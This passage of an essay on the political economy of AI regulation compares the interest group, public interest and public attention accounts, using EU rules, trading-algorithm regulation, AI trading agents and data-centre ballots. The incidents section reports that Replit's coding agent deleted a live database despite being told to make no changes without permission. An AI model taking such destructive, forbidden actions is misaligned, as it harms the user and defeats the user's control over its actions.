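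| AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

The amending law, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance harder than expected. Companies could not easily follow unfinished standards, but they had also lobbied for more time. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause, and the law granted 12 to 16 months.

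The package also narrows the definition of a safety component. AI that serves only to automate a task, assist a user or improve performance no longer counts, and the provider's stated purpose largely determines whether a system falls into this group. But the package also bans AI systems made to produce sexual images of children, or of real people without their consent, and general image generators that lack reasonable safeguards against such use. The severity of the harm explains these bans better than lobbying strength does, because the victims are scattered and mostly unorganised.

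### Incidents, losses and contracts

The interest group account predicts light rules for workplace agents everywhere, while the public interest account predicts them only where the employer bears the harm from mistakes. Distinguishing the two accounts therefore requires knowing who is harmed by the agents' mistakes.

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a project run by the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. Lemkin recovered the data, and he bore most of the harm. A month later, attackers stole access credentials from Drift, an AI chat agent that companies use for sales, and copied customer data from more than 700 organisations. This was ordinary theft, but it worked because companies had connected the agent to their customer records. Some of the people in those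 records had never heard of Drift.

Nobody has a reliable total for such losses. A company whose agent loses money has little reason to publicise it, and companies themselves reported fewer than 2 percent of matched AI incidents, which suggests that many failures stay private. The number of tasks that agents complete is also unknown, so their failure rate can't be compared with that of human staff. There is too little evidence to show whether light rules suit the actual danger.

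Contracts already manage some of the risk, because a company that buys an agent can negotiate over testing, security and who pays for errors, and it can cancel. But software contracts commonly cap the seller's liability at about a year's fees. If a company pays $200,000 a year for an agent that causes a $5 million loss, it may recover only $200,000. Insurance may not cover the rest, because since January 2026 American insurers have had standard clauses for excluding generative AI claims from general liability policies.

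A buyer that bears most of the loss still has good reason to be careful. In the invented example below, an agent's errors cost $1 million a year in total. Human checks would cost $300,000 and prevent 80 percent of the errors.

| Who suffers the errors | Share of outsiders' losses that the employer has to repay | Employer's saving from the checks | Does it pay for them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer $900,000, outsiders $100,000 | None | $720,000 | Yes |
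| Employer $200,000, outsiders $800,000 | 10% | $224,000 | No |
| Employer $200,000, outsiders $800,000 | 60% | $544,000 | Yes |

The checks are worth paying for in all three cases because they cost $300,000 and prevent $800,000 of harm. In the second case the employer skips them because injured outsiders rarely recover their losses. Contracts can't solve this, because the outsiders are not parties to them. General liability can solve it only if people notice the harm, trace it to the agent and find it worth suing over.

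Contracts and liability are probably enough for an agent that writes internal reports, but they are weaker safeguards when an agent refuses $40 refunds or quietly filters out job applicants. Colorado and the EU chose to regulate some decisions like these, as a public interest theorist would want, then cut back or postponed the rules after businesses objected. Lobbying isn't needed to explain the light rules on other uses, since agents are new and legislators have proposed few laws about them for anyone to defeat.

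### Following an automated order

Trading firms also bear much of the cost of their own mistakes, but regulators do not rely on contracts alone. Their rules cover an algorithm from when it is written until its orders reach an exchange.

In the United States, FINRA has since 2017 required its member firms to register the people primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly changing a trading algorithm, or for supervising that work day to day. They must pass a securities trader's exam. According to the SEC order that approved the rule, a lead developer has to register, but the people working under that developer generally don't. If an AI agent wrote the code, the person directing it would probably have to register.

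In the EU, MiFID II, a financial markets law that has applied since 2018, requires firms to test algorithms outside live trading before using them. Firms must also check that their systems work properly with those of each exchange. At least once a year, they must stress-test their systems at twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. Firms that trade at high frequency need authorisation from a national regulator.

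Each order must then pass a filter. The American market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers to block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits, or look erroneous or duplicated. The broker, not the customer, must control the filter. European firms face similar limits on price and size.

Once trading begins, European firms must monitor it in real time, receive alerts within five seconds, and be able to cancel all their outstanding orders at once. Exchanges on both sides of the Atlantic also pause trading when prices move too far too fast.

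On the four-level scale, these are duties of conduct plus a licence, heavier than almost anything that applies to other workplace software.

### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Two accidents shaped this system. In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent, much of it within minutes, and then recovered most of the loss. The official investigation traced the start to a mutual fund that used an algorithm to sell $4.1 billion of stock index futures. The algorithm was set to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As fast traders passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose, so the algorithm sold faster. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those of moments before.

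The SEC had proposed the market access rule that January, before the crash. The rule's filter might not have stopped the crash anyway, because the fund meant to sell and could afford to. The pauses on trading in individual shares, which began that June, were a more direct response. The popular summary, in which each accident produced the rule that would have prevented it, is therefore too simple.

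A software failure at Knight Capital, a large trading firm, tested the market access rule on August 1, 2012. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight order-routing servers. On the eighth, the update reactivated an old function that kept sending orders without recognising that it had already filled them. In 45 minutes the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212, and Knight traded 397 million shares. Finextra reports that prices moved erratically in more than 140 stocks. Internal emails sent before the market opened had mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them.

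Knight Capital's trading error lost it more than $460 million and nearly bankrupted it (Los Angeles Times, 2013). Investors rescued the firm, and it later merged with a rival. The SEC fined Knight $12 million, the first penalty under the market access rule (SEC, 2013). The fine was under 3 percent of what Knight had already lost, so the accident was a far stronger deterrent. Knight had a position limit on the account involved, but had not linked it to anything that would stop the orders.

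### Why finance polices itself

Even if Knight's owners bore most of the loss, a rule could protect others, because brokers guarantee their customers' trades. Suppose a customer with $10 million sends $1 billion of mistaken orders through a broker, and prices move 3 percent against it. The customer loses $30 million and can pay only $10 million, so the broker owes the remaining $20 million. If the broker fails too, the clearing house that stands behind the trades may have to draw on money from its other members.

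Each large financial firm therefore has a considerable stake in its rivals' controls. The potential victims of a runaway algorithm include banks, brokers and clearing houses, which are as organised as the firms that might cause the accident. This was missing from the simple prediction, which was based on scattered investors being the main victims. A broker that already filtered orders also had a commercial reason to want the rule, because filters slow orders slightly and the fastest traders could move to brokers without them.

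The public interest account does well here too, perhaps better. It predicted conduct duties for everyone and licences for firms whose errors could spread, which is close to what the EU adopted. The interest group account predicted rules that established firms already met, but Knight was an established firm that did not meet them. Because losses that spread through the financial system harm both the public and well-organised firms, the rules that survived don't show which account is right, though the proposals that failed help a little more.

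In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading. It would have required risk controls and testing, made some firms that trade only for themselves register for the first time, and let the government inspect algorithms' source code without a subpoena. Trading firms treat that code as their most valuable secret, and they fought the proposal. The CFTC softened the source-code provision in 2016, then withdrew the proposal in 2020 and adopted a short set of principles that require exchanges to prevent and limit disruptions.

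In 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on predictive data analytics, software that firms use to predict or influence what investors do. An app might nudge customers to trade more because the broker earns money on each trade. The rule would have required brokers and advisers to eliminate such conflicts of interest or neutralise their effect. The industry argued that the rule's definition was broad enough to cover ordinary spreadsheets. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

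The rule that survived mainly protects financial firms from one another, while the one that would have protected small customers from their brokers was withdrawn. We'd expect this if organised victims get more protection than scattered ones. But the sample is tiny, and both withdrawals came after a change of president brought in regulators who favoured lighter rules. The complaint about spreadsheets also had some merit. Small investors do win some protection, as the SEC has required brokers since 2020 to act in retail customers' best interest when recommending an investment.

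### AI agents with brokerage accounts

The difference between these two kinds of victim became more important in the spring of 2026, when the brokerage app Robinhood began letting customers connect AI agents that trade for them. Less than a month later, seven House Democrats wrote to the SEC (Miczulski, *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*). Foster and Sherman (2026) and their colleagues pointed out that brokers' disclosures deny any duty to supervise or audit the agents, while the agents' developers operate largely outside securities law. They asked who is liable when an agent goes wrong and urged the SEC to revisit the questions raised by its abandoned 2023 proposal.

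In a speech published in May, *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*, the SEC's chairman had already called it a mistake to think that AI needs an entirely new regulatory regime, and said that firms remain responsible for the tools they deploy (Atkins, 2026). This leaves responsibility largely unclear when a customer brings an agent that the broker says it did not deploy. According to LexBlog (2026), it is unresolved whether such an agent gives investment advice in the legal sense and, if it does, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. The article predicts that the SEC will decide case by case, perhaps over years of litigation.

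The CFTC is at a similar stage. At a public forum on October 28, its chairman, Michael Selig, asked who is accountable for software that trades cryptocurrency on a user's behalf. He gave the example of a refrigerator that earns returns on the cryptocurrency it holds, according to EconoTimes' *CFTC Chair Selig Raises Accountability Questions for Crypto-Trading Agents* (2026). Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reports that he has promised a "grounded" approach that is mindful of the risks. He has also asked the industry for advice.

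Existing rules cover part of the danger. An agent's orders still pass through the broker's filter, which should catch an order for a million shares from an account that can afford ten. But the filter protects the broker and the market, so it may pass every order if an agent misreads a rumour and loses a customer's $20,000 in a series of modest trades. A public interest theorist could accept this because the customer chose the agent, provided the customer was able to judge it. According to the House letter, customers may be unable to, since the output of these systems is hard to predict or audit.

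Many small accounts could also cause a large accident. Foster and Sherman worry that agents trained on similar data will make the same trades at the same time. If 410,000 customers' agents each sold $10,000 of shares within the same few minutes, they would sell as much as the mutual fund did in 2010, and no broker's filter would flag any single order. Trading pauses might contain the fall, but banks and brokers would be among those exposed. If interest group power drives regulation, regulators will act quickly on this herding because it threatens those firms, but will rely on disclosure to deal with customers' own losses. If risk drives regulation, they will also set some standard for the agents themselves.

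## Public opinion and publicity as a rival explanation

A rival to both the interest group and public interest accounts holds that rules follow public fear and attention. Customers who lose money to a trading agent have no lobby, but one customer's well-publicised ruin could lead to rules protecting them when years of unnoticed losses would not. States passed their companion chatbot laws in roughly this way, after several teenagers had died.

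### What frightens people

In *Perception of Risk* (1987), the psychologist Paul Slovic described surveys in which different groups ranked 30 activities and technologies from most to least risky.

| Activity or technology | League of Women Voters members | College students | Risk experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 7 |

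The experts' rankings closely followed estimated deaths per year. The other groups' rankings differed because these groups meant something broader by "risk". They could also estimate deaths fairly well when researchers asked them to, so ignorance of the figures doesn't explain the difference.

Slovic and his colleagues traced most of the difference to two qualities. People dread a hazard if they can't control it, if it could kill many at once, or if the people at risk are not the ones who benefit. They also worry about hazards that are new, invisible or slow to take effect. Dread mattered more, and the more people dreaded a hazard, the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

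These groups were small, with 40 League members and 15 experts, and the surveys date from the late 1970s. Slovic also argued that the public's idea of risk includes legitimate concerns that experts leave out, such as whether a danger is fair. A government that regulates what people dread may therefore be serving the public interest, which makes the fear account harder to separate from the public interest account.

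For AI, Slovic's findings predict strict rules for chatbots that talk to suicidal children, because the harm is both dreadful and new, and for driverless vehicles, because passengers have no control. An office agent that wrongly refuses refunds frightens few people, so the findings predict few rules for it, even if it does more harm in total.

### How publicity feeds on itself

Fear can also grow without any change in the danger, as the economist Timur Kuran and the law professor Cass Sunstein explained in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999). People judge a danger by how easily examples come to mind, so each person who talks about it makes it seem more likely to others. Some people join in because they assume the others know something, and some because they don't want to look callous. Kuran and Sunstein call activists who set off this process on purpose "availability entrepreneurs".

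Suppose ten legislators are deciding whether to support a rule. The first will support it whatever the others do, the second will if one colleague already does, the third if two do, and so on. All ten end up in favour. But if the second legislator instead waits for two colleagues, only the first supports the rule and it fails 9 to 1. The risk and the lobbying are the same in both cases, so a researcher who measured only those could not predict the result.

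Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, built beside a buried chemical dump. Residents campaigned for evacuation in the late 1970s, the national press followed the story, and in 1980 Congress created Superfund. Kuran and Sunstein thought the alarm far exceeded the evidence of harm. They proposed remedies including more scientific review and cost-benefit analysis, so that a burst of alarm would not set policy by itself.

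The theory is easier to apply after an event than before it. A well-founded alarm spreads from person to person in the same way as a false one, so a cascade does not show that people overreacted. Showing that also requires an estimate of the underlying hazard.

### Quiet issues and noisy ones

Political scientist Pepper Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) uses public attention to explain when business wins. Culpepper studied the rules on hostile corporate takeovers in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands. Few voters care about takeover law. Managers' organisations knew the subject better than legislators or reporters did, and they generally got the rules they wanted, whichever party governed. Managers had less influence over executive pay once it made headlines, because politicians could then win votes by opposing business. Culpepper measured salience, the attention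 an issue gets, by newspaper coverage.

Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) disputes Olson's claim that large, scattered groups rarely get their way. Trumbull found that scattered interests often won in European and American consumer policy, including credit, medicines and shop hours. He argued that their weakness helps them, because people suspect a small, rich group of serving itself but tend to believe one that claims to speak for everybody. An industry that wants a policy therefore needs allies with a public justification, and activists and officials can bargain over the terms. These alliances, which he calls legitimacy coalitions, resemble Yandle's bootleggers and Baptists, except that the Baptists have more influence over the result.

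### A joint prediction

Culpepper's argument fits the Grossman and Helpman model, in which a government gives a weight of 1 + ψ to a dollar gained by an organised group and ψ to a dollar gained by anyone else. Publicity should raise ψ, because voters are more likely to punish a politician who ignores them on an issue they follow. But few voters read beyond the headlines to the definitions in a law.

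In the earlier example, a safety rule would cost an industry 10 and save the public 25. The industry also wants an exemption that would save it 4 and cost the public 10. Suppose publicity doubles ψ from 0.5 to 1.

| Decision | Public attention | Weighted gain or loss to industry | Weighted gain or loss to the public | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule | Low | 15 | 12.5 | Rejected |
| Adopt the rule | High | 20 | 25 | Adopted |
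| Add the exemption | Low | 6 | 5 | Granted |
| Add the exemption | High | 8 | 10 | Refused |

If voters pay attention to a rule but not to its exemption, the government adopts both. We would therefore expect public attention to determine whether a rule that an industry opposes passes, and organised groups to determine its details.

The chatbot laws fit this well. Publicity about the deaths came before the laws, and the exemptions for embedded chatbots got little attention outside the specialist press. The Illinois therapy law fits less well, since a professional association started that campaign and nobody with comparable strength in the legislature opposed it. The prediction therefore has to be limited to rules that face organised opposition. Colorado's 2024 law on automated decisions is a harder case because it passed even though few of the people it protected knew about it. Publicity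 therefore isn't strictly necessary for a law to pass, but the Colorado law's most expensive duties never took effect.

### What surveys on AI measure

Fear of AI, a possible driver of regulation, is widespread. Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research poll of 2,140 American adults, conducted September 24–28, 2026. In it, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast in the United States and 8 percent said too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The share saying "too fast" was 76 percent among Democrats and 54 percent among Republicans.

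Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that about eight in ten respondents said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half gave that priority to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

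These answers show which way opinion leans but not how much people care. The question on priorities let people call everything important, so nobody had to choose between economic growth and safety. Someone can also think AI is moving too fast but vote only on the price of groceries, so a politician could ignore that worry without losing their vote. Answers about AI in general also can't explain why states regulate some uses more strictly than others.

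People's answers vary widely when surveys ask about particular uses of AI. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 adults in June 2025 for *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025). It found that 74 percent thought AI should play at least a small role in forecasting the weather, while 73 percent thought it should play no role in advising people about their faith in God. Older Pew surveys asked about uses that states have since considered regulating. Pew asked 10,260 adults about driverless cars in November 2021 and 11,004 adults about the other uses in December 2022.

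| Use | What Pew found | State rules by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health support | 79% would not want to use an AI chatbot for it | Bans on AI therapy in seven states |
| Hiring | 71% opposed letting AI make the final decision | Notice and human review in Colorado, from 2027 |
| Driverless cars | 63% would not want to ride in one | Allowed in many states, some with permits |
| Diagnosis and treatment | 60% would be uncomfortable if their own doctor relied on AI | Some limits, mostly on insurers and on AI working alone |

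Differences in public opinion across AI uses don't match differences in the rules. Most people disliked all four uses, and opinion on therapy and hiring differs by only eight points. Yet seven states ban AI therapy, while Colorado requires little more than notice and review for AI hiring. Therapists had an association to press for a ban, and job applicants had none. The joint prediction implies this pattern, although AI therapy may also be more dangerous than AI hiring.

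The comparison is rough because the questions differ. Refusing to ride in a driverless car isn't the same as wanting to ban it for others. The surveys are also old, and attitudes have probably changed, since many young adults now ask AI about their mental health. But because the surveys are old, laws passed from 2025 onwards could not have influenced the answers. Pew's older surveys had no question about office agents, so they can't show whether light rules on them reflect public indifference.

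### The votes on data centres

Data centres, which house the computers that run AI and other online services, provide a better test of whether scattered people can beat a rich industry. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states sided against data centres on 40 of 41 local measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026).

| Type of measure | Number | Result |
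|---|---|---|
| Full or partial bans | 17 | All passed |
| Temporary pauses, zoning rules, required local votes or financial guarantees | 8 | All passed |
| Permission for particular sites or projects | 6 | All failed |
| Non-binding questions | 9 | All went against data centres |
| Stricter review of large developments in Harwood, North Dakota | 1 | Failed |

Conserve Ohio, a cross-party volunteer campaign, backed charter amendments in ten cities and villages and won them all, several with more than 70 percent of the vote, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026). Organisations linked to the super PAC Leading the Future spent millions on races in several states, and an affiliate spent heavily in Ohio. Ruddock, who is critical of the industry, thinks they got little for it. But much of that money went to candidates, so the results don't show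 that the industry outspent its opponents on the local measures and still lost.

The 41 places are not a random sample. Towns that welcome data centres have little reason to hold a vote, campaigners prefer to start where they expect to win, and 21 of the measures were in Ohio. Trapnell's *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (2026) cites a statewide poll that avoids part of this problem. Bowling Green State University found in October that 71 percent of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new construction, so opposition in Ohio goes well beyond the towns that voted.

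Harwood rejected its measure by 325 votes to 105. The measure would not have applied to the large data centre that Applied Digital was already building there, and it would have covered other kinds of business too. The mayor called the measure too expensive for so small a city, according to *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers* (Greenwood, 2026).

The industry won again on December 1, when voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, approved up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre already under construction (Platt's *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, counted 46 results against data centres out of 47 by mid-November, so Clarksville's two measures bring the total to 46 out of 49. Voters in Harwood and Clarksville could not have stopped the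 existing projects directly, which may explain these exceptions better than any difference in local opinion about AI.

### How a ballot removes the cost of organising

Olson's reasoning suggests that residents should usually lose such fights. Suppose a data centre would cost each of a town's 4,000 voters $150 a year in higher bills and earn its developer $5 million. Stopping it at the town council would take a lawyer, an engineer and months of meetings, and might cost $100,000. No resident would pay that to save $150 a year, and each would rather let the neighbours do it.

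A ballot removes most of this burden. Residents who are already at the polls to choose a governor need another minute to vote on the data centre, and they don't have to trust anyone else to contribute. The developer's $5 million can buy advertisements, but it no longer counts for more than a resident's $150, because each voter has one vote. Stigler expected the same of a public vote on the oil import quotas. The November results therefore don't refute his theory, which was about legislatures and agencies, but they do show that a group's power depends partly on who makes the decision.

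Somebody still has to get the question onto the ballot, and the effort required rises steeply with the size of the electorate. In Clarksville, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote on each of the two bond measures. Conserve Ohio's proposed statewide ban on large data centres needed about 413,000 valid signatures from at least half of the state's counties by July 1, according to the Ohio State University Farm Office. Even counting from the first official certification in mid-March, the volunteers would have had to collect almost 3,900 a day. They fell short (The Vindicator's *Voter issue on banning data centers in Ohio falls short of signatures* (2026)).

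The same campaign won all ten of its local votes but couldn't get a statewide vote, although most Ohioans seem to agree with it. Getting one in 2027 may be even harder. As Kasler (2026) explains in *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers*, Ohio requires signatures equal to 10 percent of the votes cast in the last election for governor, and turnout in November broke records, so the next petition will need more signatures.

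Maine's governor vetoed a statewide pause on data centres in 2026, and MultiState reports that communities across the country then turned to ballot measures, which it says citizens can start in 23 states. The incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have both supported a pause, according to Ruddock, so 2027 will test the joint prediction that publicity helps statewide limits to pass while the industry does best on the clauses that few people read, such as those on existing projects or the size at which a building counts as large. Local officials don't always follow that pattern. The day after the November elections, the select board in Hollis, Maine, lowered the threshold in its proposed pause from 25,000 square feet to 2,500, which would cover many more buildings.

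Data centres are an imperfect guide to AI rules for two reasons. First, residents near a site are not a purely diffuse interest. They may lose sleep or property value, and they already know one another, so they are easier to organise than job applicants across fifty states who were rejected by the same software. Much of the benefit of a data centre also goes to people elsewhere who can't vote in the town, so a ballot gives power to locals at the expense of a larger and even more scattered group. Second, none of these measures limits what anybody may do with AI. A therapy chatbot or a hiring tool has no local site for residents to oppose, and a town can't keep it out with a zoning rule.

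### Who produces the publicity

The most serious objection to the fear account is that public attention depends on organised groups, which find the victims, call the reporters and write the petitions. If these groups produce the fear, then publicity is one of the ways interest groups get what they want, and the fear account is part of the interest group account rather than a rival to it.

Good evidence supports the objection. Conserve Ohio was behind many of the November votes in Ohio, which Gearino (2026), in *How Data Center Opponents Won the Election*, calls the epicentre of the movement. According to Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, Black environmental organisers had fought data centres for years before the rest of the country noticed. Kuran and Sunstein's availability entrepreneurs are also organisers.

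But the groups that get attention are often not powerful by the standards of Olson's theory. AI companies have money but are unpopular. Even offering people a share of the gains may not win them over, since President Trump's "data center dividend" appears to have backfired, according to Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). An interest group theorist can reply, as Callander does, that sympathy is a form of power like money or votes. But researchers would have to measure sympathy before the vote, because if they infer it only after a poor group has won, the theory can explain any result.

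Events also draw attention that nobody planned. Platt (2026) found in *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* that opposition in Clarksville began only after developers started to clear trees from the site. Fossil fuel donations began to sway votes on nuclear power in Congress only after Chernobyl, which suggests that organisation and attention depend on each other.

Some of the clearest evidence that attention has its own effect on policy comes from disaster relief. The economists Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), studied about 5,000 natural disasters between 1968 and 2002. The American government was less likely to send help when a disaster happened during the Olympic Games, which filled the news. A disaster during the Games needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of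 relief as one on an ordinary day. Interest groups don't control whether a disaster coincides with the Games, and the victims' needs don't depend on it, so news coverage is the most plausible explanation.

The effect on regulation could be smaller, because sending relief is quicker and less contentious than passing a law, and few industries lobby against it. Researchers could use the same method for AI by comparing incidents that became public in quiet news weeks with similar ones that broke during an election or a war. If the incidents from quiet weeks led to more bills, attention would matter regardless of which interests had organised. If the exemptions were equally wide in the bills that followed both kinds of incident, that would support the other half of the joint prediction, that organised groups decide the details.
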